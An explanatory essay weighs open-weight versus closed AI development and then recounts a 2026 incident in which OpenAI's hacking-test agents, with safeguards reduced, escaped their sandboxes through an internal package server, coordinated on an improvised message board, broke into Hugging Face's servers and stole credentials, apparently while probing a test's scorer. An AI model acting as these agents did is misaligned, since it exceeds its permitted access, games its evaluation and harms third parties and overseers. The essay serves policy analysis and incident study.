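# Open versus closed AI development: the safety arguments and the incidents used to make them

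## What open and closed development mean, and what each side claims

In open development, a company publishes some or all of what it made in building an AI model, so that other people can run, study and change the model. In closed development, the company keeps the model on computers it controls and lets outsiders use it through an app or a paid service, or not at all. OpenAI has done both. It said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model in full, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts. It kept GPT-3 and most of its later language models closed, but in August 2025 it released two, called gpt-oss, for anyone to download.

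AI incidents renew the argument over whether open or closed development is safer. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a central repository for open models, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded that safety "will be solved in the open". Others conclude from such incidents that powerful models need tighter restriction. The argument depends heavily on what "open" means, because people use the word for three things a company can do independently: publishing a model's weights, giving outsiders access to a model, and publishing the record of an incident.

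### Weights, access and incident records

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A computer uses billions of them to turn a user's question into an answer. Training is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy can run the model without asking permission, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also undo the model's safety training.

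An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but the term means more in software, and most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code or data. Someone who downloads a Meta Llama model can run and alter it, within the terms of a fairly restrictive licence, but cannot rebuild it from scratch or inspect its training data. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The developer can change the model, limit access to it or withdraw it, and can monitor how each customer uses it, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes.

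There are many levels of access between open and closed. Bengio and colleagues start with models that nobody outside the company can use, such as Google's Flamingo. They then list models that people can reach only through one application (Midjourney v7), models that programmers can call from their own software (Claude 4), models that customers can also fine-tune on the developer's servers (GPT-5), and models with downloadable weights (Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1). BigScience's BLOOM also came with data and code, but its licence limits how it can be used. A fully open release removes those limits. Access can also vary by user. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that is not available to the public.

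Several writers call the choice between open and closed a false one. Krakovna, in *Clopen AI* (2016), asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), wrote that openness is "not a binary variable" and has many dimensions, each a matter of degree. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), proposed that developers open a model in tiers, and only as far as they can show to be safe. Openness does come in degrees, but a developer cannot undo the release of downloadable weights. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public.

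Publishing a model's weights is also separate from publishing records of its incidents. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that published weights do not guarantee transparency about how a model was built or what harm it has done since. A company can keep its weights closed and still publish a full account of how its agent broke into someone's server, including transcripts of what the agent reasoned and did, while another can publish its weights and disclose nothing else. Özcan and colleagues give a mild example of the second case, in which Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without any public assessment against its own safety framework. This limits what an incident can prove about the value of open weights. If outsiders cannot work out what went wrong because the company holds the logs, downloadable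 weights would not have given them the logs.

### The two cases

The first argument for openness is that it lets more people examine a model. Kapoor and colleagues write that much of the research on how models work internally and how they fail requires the weights, and that closed services hinder other research too. Companies retire old models, so nobody can repeat experiments on them, and their filters block outputs that some researchers want to study. Outsiders who have the weights can also check a developer's claims without its permission. Bostrom adds a reason to think that outside scrutiny helps safety more than performance. Results soon correct a team that overrates its system's abilities, but a team that overrates its system's safety may get no such feedback for a long time. Outsiders are less likely to make the same mistake.

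Kapoor and colleagues also worry about everyone depending on the same few systems, and compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that put a vast number of computers at risk at once. Some defenders of openness think concentrated control is the main danger. In a statement reprinted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said the dangers of proprietary systems that will filter everyone's information are much greater than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones.

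Two of these arguments are weaker than they look. Anyone may inspect an open model, but there is no guarantee that anyone competent will, and Bengio and colleagues say only that openness makes it more likely that people find flaws. Openness can also make many products depend on the same model. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to produce more variety because people customise them, but Bostrom expected that laboratories sharing one code base might all inherit the same flaw. If many products are built from the same downloaded weights, the original developer has no way to push a repair to all of them.

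Advocates of restriction argue that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A user of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing and run it at home without the filters or monitoring. Only one skilled person needs to do this, because others can then use copies of the altered model. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Developers can test before release how much harm a model could do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models in 2025.

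Developers of closed models keep these options, but the options don't always work. Users get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded requests, and have removed them by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. Monitoring is difficult because a request to find holes in a piece of software looks much the same whether it comes from the software's owner or an attacker. Closed weights can also be stolen if the company's security fails. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights by December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that people can trivially disable the safeguards on open models, but that these safeguards still protect against accidents and unsophisticated users.

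### Marginal risk

Both open and closed releases carry risk, so a list of possible misuses of an open model does little to show which is safer. Kapoor and colleagues focus on marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with a release beyond the harm they could already do without it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose criminals in one country commit 1,000 email frauds a year with existing tools. A company publishes the weights of a new model, and the count rises to 1,040. The marginal risk of the release is the 40 additional frauds a year. Now suppose the company could have sold the same model as a closed service, and criminals who got past its filters would have raised the count to 1,030. Compared with the closed service, open release adds only 10 frauds. But suppose banks also use the published weights to build a fraud detector they could not have built otherwise, and it stops 25 cases.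 The count falls to 1,015, which is 15 fewer than with the closed service. These results differ only because the baseline and the defences changed, and people who argue about a release often make different assumptions about both without saying so.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps to make these assumptions explicit. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, gives evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. They assessed seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not establish an added risk on their own. Kapoor and colleagues note that this doesn't make the studies wrong, and it doesn't show that the risk is low.

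They then assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They found it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models let people with no particular skill produce pictures of a specific person, run on a phone, and can't be withdrawn. They found it low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep having better tools. They made this assessment in February 2024, when models were far weaker, and a strong enough open model could make that assumption false.

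Measuring marginal risk can also miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new release increases the number of frauds by 4 percent. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them, 1,000 frauds have become about 1,480. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, also uses marginal risk, but it cautions in the *Background* chapter of its 2024 report on open weights that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

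### When publishing a danger helps defenders

Researchers sometimes produce work that is itself dangerous, such as a method of attack or a tool that makes attacks easier. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing such work helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge but would not have found it on their own, so attackers of middling ability gain most. Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, if somebody can work on a remedy, and, most importantly, if a remedy exists and can spread easily.

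Computer security researchers generally publish software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch. This makes sense because attackers had a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway, and a programmer can often write a patch within weeks that closes the hole completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. The master-key systems in hotels and office buildings are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out the master key from a single ordinary one, which anyone with a key to one room could use at once. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and that would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing was normal in his field.

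Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse, like the flaw in the locks, would be hard to fix. They cited criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software patch can fix. Programs that detect AI output offer limited help, because attackers can use them to pick out the fakes that escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

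Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism rests largely on misuse that targets people. Harm from an AI system that finds software vulnerabilities is easier to prevent by patching, provided defenders can patch the vulnerabilities as fast as the system finds them. Accidents, which Shevlane and Dafoe discuss only in an appendix, are different because the main remedy for a defective system is to repair it. An account of how an agent escaped from a test can help other developers close the same gap, and it usually helps an attacker much less than the agent's weights would.

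They also reject an excuse that the marginal-risk test seems to permit, that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They say a researcher should ask which decision the whole field ought to adopt. If ten companies each published on the grounds that the other nine would, together they would cause the 1,480 frauds.

### Bostrom on openness and racing

Bostrom's 2017 analysis concerns future AI systems that are at least as capable as people. He wrote mainly about promptly publishing source code and scientific ideas, before the dispute centred on trained weights.

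His chief worry is that if every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader in the race will be only slightly ahead, with computing power and data making most of the difference. Some of the machinery for controlling an advanced system might have to be built after the rest of the system works, and take six months. A laboratory with a year's lead could stop to build it, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful rival. Safety measures that make the system slower or less able create the same problem. With enough competitors close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without the precautions.

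Bostrom weighs this against two advantages of openness: outsiders can find and correct mistakes, and a small group is less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI. He is sceptical of a third argument, that many rival AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because systems built from shared code may fail in the same way. He also sees a problem with the compromise of being open now and closing when the stakes rise, because a laboratory that keeps that option has not really committed itself to sharing anything.

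Bostrom's recommendations depend on what is being opened. He considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else, and openness about a project's goals and governance mostly good. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, and that openness about code and science becomes doubtful as advanced AI gets close. Someone who agrees with him can therefore support open safety research and still oppose releasing the most capable models' weights. The race argument applies only partly to weights, because rivals who download a finished model do not learn everything they need to build the next one.

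### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI faced these questions in February 2019, when it presented GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It declined to release the full model at first because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published a paper and a much smaller version instead, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI staggered the releases to leave time for studying risks and benefits, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its longer report on the project.

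Outside partners did some of the research. Cornell University studied how easily generated text deceives people, the Middlebury Institute extremist uses, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. By August, OpenAI had reported that 72 percent of readers in one group found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. It had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding the original was pointless.

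When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system might need to catch 99.9 percent or more. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it admitted that it could not know of every threat.

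That last finding is equally consistent with the caution being needless, the caution helping, and the model being too weak to be worth misusing. By November other groups had released larger models, so the final step probably added little risk. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the point was to have a precedent ready for models that mattered more.

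### What the US government and the international report concluded

Five years later, the US government was considering the question. An executive order of October 2023 asked for advice on open weights, and NTIA collected 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. NTIA advised the government to gather evidence, track how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It acknowledged that, under this plan, proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only after somebody has released it. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

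By February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues published the international report, the lag that NTIA wanted to track had shrunk, and they put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. They take no side on whether governments should restrict weights. They think the benefits of release may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. For more capable models, they see no dependable technical fix. Removing harmful material from the training data resists tampering about ten times better than defences that developers add afterwards, but it may also remove useful abilities, and determined users can still retrain a model on harmful examples. They insist that developers assess the risks before releasing open weights, including what the model can do once somebody has fine-tuned its protections away.

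## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and what it was said to prove

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line and can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. These agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended.

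### From a hacking test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find flaws in software and exploit them. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to know the most its models could do, so it had made them less inclined to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the filters that block such work in its public products. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, and the other was a research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August attributes most of the attack to the prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

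Each agent ran in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct access to the internet. The sandboxes' only outside connection was to an internal server running a program called Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. Agents had been misusing this server since May. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI mistakenly gave an agent a task that depended on files in Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get out through Artifactory, but wrote a file to the server in the process. Four days later another agent, which was also missing a file, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. On 8 July, agents working on hacking tasks reached the public internet through Artifactory.

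The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about the test, including solutions. Both companies at first described what followed as an attempt to steal the answers. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer.

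The agents took over a poorly protected coding environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. They then uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal secret files and later run the agents' own commands. With the passwords and keys they found, they went from one foothold to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July the agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but it never reached the company's products.

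The first figures for the size of the attack were imprecise. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, refers in the same sentence to "tens of thousands" of automated actions and more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face gave better figures on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reprinted its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The recovered actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. In an animated replay of the attack, Hugging Face puts their number at 17,613, in about 6,280 clusters. The true number may be higher, since Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered. The dates also cover the agents' preparations on the outside base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's own production servers to 11–13 July, which fits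 the early reports of a weekend attack.

The damage was small for an intrusion this deep. According to the timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted three partial datasets in its post-mortem. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

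### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's statement of 21 July gave the impression that both companies had detected the attack. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and that Hugging Face had already begun containing it when the two teams spoke. The Stack, a technology news site, called the statement "exceptionally detail-thin".

Later accounts are less flattering. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists dates from OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference, and OpenAI's technical report adds details. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research computers, but nobody yet connected it with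 Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers eleven days after the first recorded action and four days after Hugging Face went public. Perrigo (2026) wrote in the TIME article *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees were unaware for "several days", which is true but understates the delay.

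OpenAI had also seen the behaviour behind the attack well before July. In late May an internal team watched an agent use the message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed the server by overloading it. The next day, investigators found that agents had given themselves administrator privileges on it. OpenAI closed the security holes it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, one day before agents got out again.

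OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" them. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July how much the agents were communicating. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* cites another cause from the report, that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

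### The asymmetry problem

After the break-in, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried to analyze the log with leading closed models through their developers' paid services, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face wrote that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

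Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in mid-June, and ran it on its own machines. The company used it to rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this work took hours with AI, when it usually takes days. It later used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted. Running the model locally also meant that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in the log had to leave the company.

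The hosted models' rules delayed the people investigating the attack, while no usage policy bound the attacker. Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem". On 16 July the company still did not know which model had been used. It guessed that someone had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses were wrong, as the attack came from closed models whose developer had turned down their safeguards for a test.

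Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or reproduce its requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models would have complied if given shorter extracts or a fuller explanation. The refusals also had a political cause. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the Trump administration had forced companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026, in Fortune) describes how the administration used export controls in June to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that someone had bypassed one model's safeguards on hacking tasks. A company under such pressure has good reason to make its filters refuse doubtful requests. But it could loosen them for customers it trusts, so such refusals are not a necessary result of keeping weights closed.

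### How the story grew

According to Hugging Face's disclosure, the company's own monitoring system detected the intrusion. That system uses a language model, which Hugging Face does not name, to sort security signals. The company describes using GLM-5.2 afterwards to analyse the log. It separately describes containing the attack by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials.

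Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* and SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* kept to this, crediting GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. Perrigo, however, reported that Hugging Face said it was "only able to detect the intrusion" by using a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed one had refused to help. Forlini also credited the Chinese model with detection. The chip maker Nvidia wrote in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the announcement of an industry alliance for open security tools, that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the actions "and contain the intrusion". TechSpot also reported that the model helped contain it.

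Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from logs that it retrieved from their outside base. It was already fighting the intrusion when it retrieved them, so it could not have detected the intrusion by analysing them. Nvidia's version is closer to the truth, since a company can replace the right credentials once it knows which ones an intruder has touched. But Hugging Face does not credit GLM-5.2 with containing the intrusion.

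These differences affect how much the open model helped. If Hugging Face had needed GLM-5.2 to detect the intrusion, then without open weights the agents might have stayed in its systems for weeks. By its own account, Hugging Face would have caught them anyway but spent longer finding out what they had taken. On that account, the time saved was the open model's marginal benefit, the counterpart of marginal risk. A delay of days matters when stolen passwords may still work, but it does not support Help Net Security's summary that effective defence "would have been impossible" with the restricted commercial models. After the weekend attack, Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes "any day of the week", which points to a more ordinary weakness in how it handled alerts at weekends.

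The people retelling the story had business interests in how it was told. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run open models. On 3 September its chief executive announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Delangue told CNBC that Hugging Face had approached Nvidia over the summer, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*. OpenAI used its statement about the attack to encourage defenders to apply for trusted access to its closed models. These interests don't make anyone's claims false, but the disclosure of 16 July is the best guide to what GLM-5.2 did, because Hugging Face wrote it before it knew that a closed-model company was responsible.

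### Would openness have prevented it?

Delangue's best-known comment on the incident appeared at the end of OpenAI's statement of 21 July. He said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", and that it would be solved "in the open, collaboratively, with broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

Delangue's comment reads as an argument for publishing model weights, though it does not mention them, because he heads the main repository for open models. He had made that argument to Fortune the day before, when he said of the log analysis, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

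His first point holds up. OpenAI kept its prototype's weights private, and the prototype still broke into another company, so closed weights are not enough to prevent harm. Secrecy probably made things worse, since weeks of warnings stayed inside OpenAI.

The attack does not show that publishing the weights would have prevented it. The agents escaped during an internal test, before any question of release arose. A company that intends to publish a model's weights needs to run the same kind of test, with safeguards reduced, because users will be able to remove those safeguards. OpenAI's containment failed. Many agents shared one set of credentials for a server that could reach the internet, and staff let a run continue after an alert. Hugging Face's software for processing datasets also had flaws. Publishing the weights would not have fixed any of these problems. Delangue himself later blamed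 the attack on engineering mistakes, according to Hindustan Times. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew a lesson about liability, asking why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

The best argument for release is that outside researchers with the weights could have studied how far the models would go to finish a task, and might have spotted the danger first. But they would have had little time to study the prototype. Willison dates the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June, four weeks before the escape. Researchers could have studied GPT-5.6 Sol for longer, but it played the smaller part in the attack. They would also have needed a similar setting, because much of what the agents achieved depended on sharing discoveries, and METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board.

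Release would also have had drawbacks. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the prototype, and it moved the weights into restricted storage. It could not have done that with copies on other people's computers. During the test, GPT-5.6 agents with reduced safeguards also ran code on a Hugging Face worker and copied private data. If its weights had been published, anyone could have used that model to attack a target of their choice.

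This case gives much better support to sharing information about incidents. Neither company identified the attacker on its own. Hugging Face had a record of the intrusion, and OpenAI had a store of stolen credentials. Once OpenAI asked about the credentials, the two companies connected their investigations within a day. OpenAI also reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, which could then patch them for other customers. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis supports this kind of disclosure, because a remedy exists and can spread easily.

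Sharing information earlier might have helped more. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack. But on 10 July an agent found fourteen more exposed tokens in a public Hugging Face dataset and posted them on the message board for others to use. If OpenAI had recognised the May episode at the time and reported it, Hugging Face would have had six weeks to look for exposed tokens.

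OpenAI could have shared all of this while keeping its weights closed. Delangue's demands after the attack fit this reading. He asked OpenAI for the agents' records and, according to The Next Web, for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI would not have had to publish a model to provide either.

### Would trusted access have been enough?

Delangue also called for "broad access to AI for every defender". Trusted-access programmes can provide that without publishing weights. SC Media points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had such programmes when the attack happened. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

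Hugging Face would probably have met fewer refusals if it had joined earlier, judging only by the programme's purpose, which is to let defenders do work that the public version blocks. But the logs contained live attack code, and even a vetted customer might have found some of it blocked.

Even with trusted access, Hugging Face would have been sending its logs, full of its own working credentials, to another company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would have been giving evidence about the attack to the attacker's developer, without either company knowing. This might have helped, because the evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, but only if somebody at OpenAI had been looking. A customer also depends on the provider's continued goodwill. Delangue told Fortune that a defender in the middle of an attack cannot risk "getting your account flagged".

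Both options need preparation. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Companies that want trusted access also need to apply in advance, because approval may take too long during an attack. Running an open-weight model also requires enough hardware, which Hugging Face had. Readers who commented on its disclosure disagreed about whether a smaller organisation could afford to run GLM-5.2.

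This leaves a good but limited argument for open weights. A defender who must keep evidence private, or cannot wait for a provider's permission, needs a capable model on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was already available and good enough to read the logs. That is a reason against taking such models away from defenders, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time. It is little help in deciding whether a company should publish the weights of a much stronger model, such as the prototype that carried out the attack.

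### Safeguards and the case for restriction

Hugging Face added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," a caveat that many people who cited the case left out. It said it was sharing its experience with the companies concerned. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, went further. Forlini quotes him as saying that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models will do, and that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security".

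Sacks is right that the safeguards hindered a defender. But whether they should be removed also depends on how many attackers they had stopped, and the incident gives no evidence about that. It does show what two capable models did with reduced safeguards. OpenAI concluded that the system-level guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Hugging Face's caveat is still the better reading. A filter that recognised vetted investigators would have solved the problem without helping anyone else to attack.

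Perrigo reports that many advocates of restriction saw the attack as a warning of worse to come once open models caught up with the models that had attacked Hugging Face. He put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones.

The incident supports this worry and weakens the case for rating the risk of open models finding software flaws as low, as Kapoor and colleagues did in 2024. It showed that agents with reduced safeguards could find unknown flaws and take over much of a company's infrastructure without human direction. The attack did not use an open model, but published weights of equal ability would put such attacks within reach of more people.

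It is harder to say how many more attackers could carry out such an intrusion if the model's weights were public. The agents ran at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI says they spent a substantial amount of computing power on reaching the internet alone. A criminal with the same weights would have to pay for the computers to run them, while a hostile government could afford to run many agents at once. Defenders could also download the model and search their own systems for flaws before an attacker did. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion and then analysed it with an existing open model, but one contained attack is not enough to show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a stronger open model.

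## The outside investigation at OpenAI and the demand for the full records

### What Delangue asked for and what OpenAI gave

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Delangue posted a list of demands on X. According to The Indian Express, he wanted OpenAI to release the agents' transcripts "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also wanted $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defences against cyberattacks. Jacobs noted in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that Delangue was asking for access to OpenAI's infrastructure rather than cash.

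OpenAI confirmed that the two companies had met, and it promised to publish a technical report. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand as of 27 July. Nothing public shows that it has granted either since. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an essay that accompanied the technical report of 26 August, contains a few dozen lines of the agents' reasoning and messages and doesn't mention the $100 million.

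OpenAI let three outside researchers read the transcripts in its San Francisco offices, a middle course between publishing the records and keeping them secret. This arrangement gives some evidence of how much outsiders can learn from a closed company that lets them in.

### Three investigators, six days

Two of the researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started a planned two days of work that evening. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, after they had questioned how it had selected their data and pointed out what was missing.

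For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was usually the name of an agent that gave hundreds of assignments to others. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

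To check how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Their seven questions included which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have gone on to do something worse, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

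The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. When it did, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers what kind of information was missing. METR states on the first page of its report that, apart from the places it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, which is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

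The researchers needed the models to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. At first, GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters interfered, much as other models' filters had when Hugging Face tried to analyse its own logs. OpenAI then gave the researchers a version without the filters, which they called crucial to their work. A developer can therefore solve the asymmetry problem for people it trusts without releasing any weights, though it helped that OpenAI wanted this work done.

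### What the investigators added

METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. It found that among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in quickly. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. A few refused, and OpenAI's essay quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

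METR found that the agents could already produce the test answers, which was the investigators' most important correction to earlier accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI had said in July that its models acted only to solve the test, and Hugging Face's analysis seemed to confirm it. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

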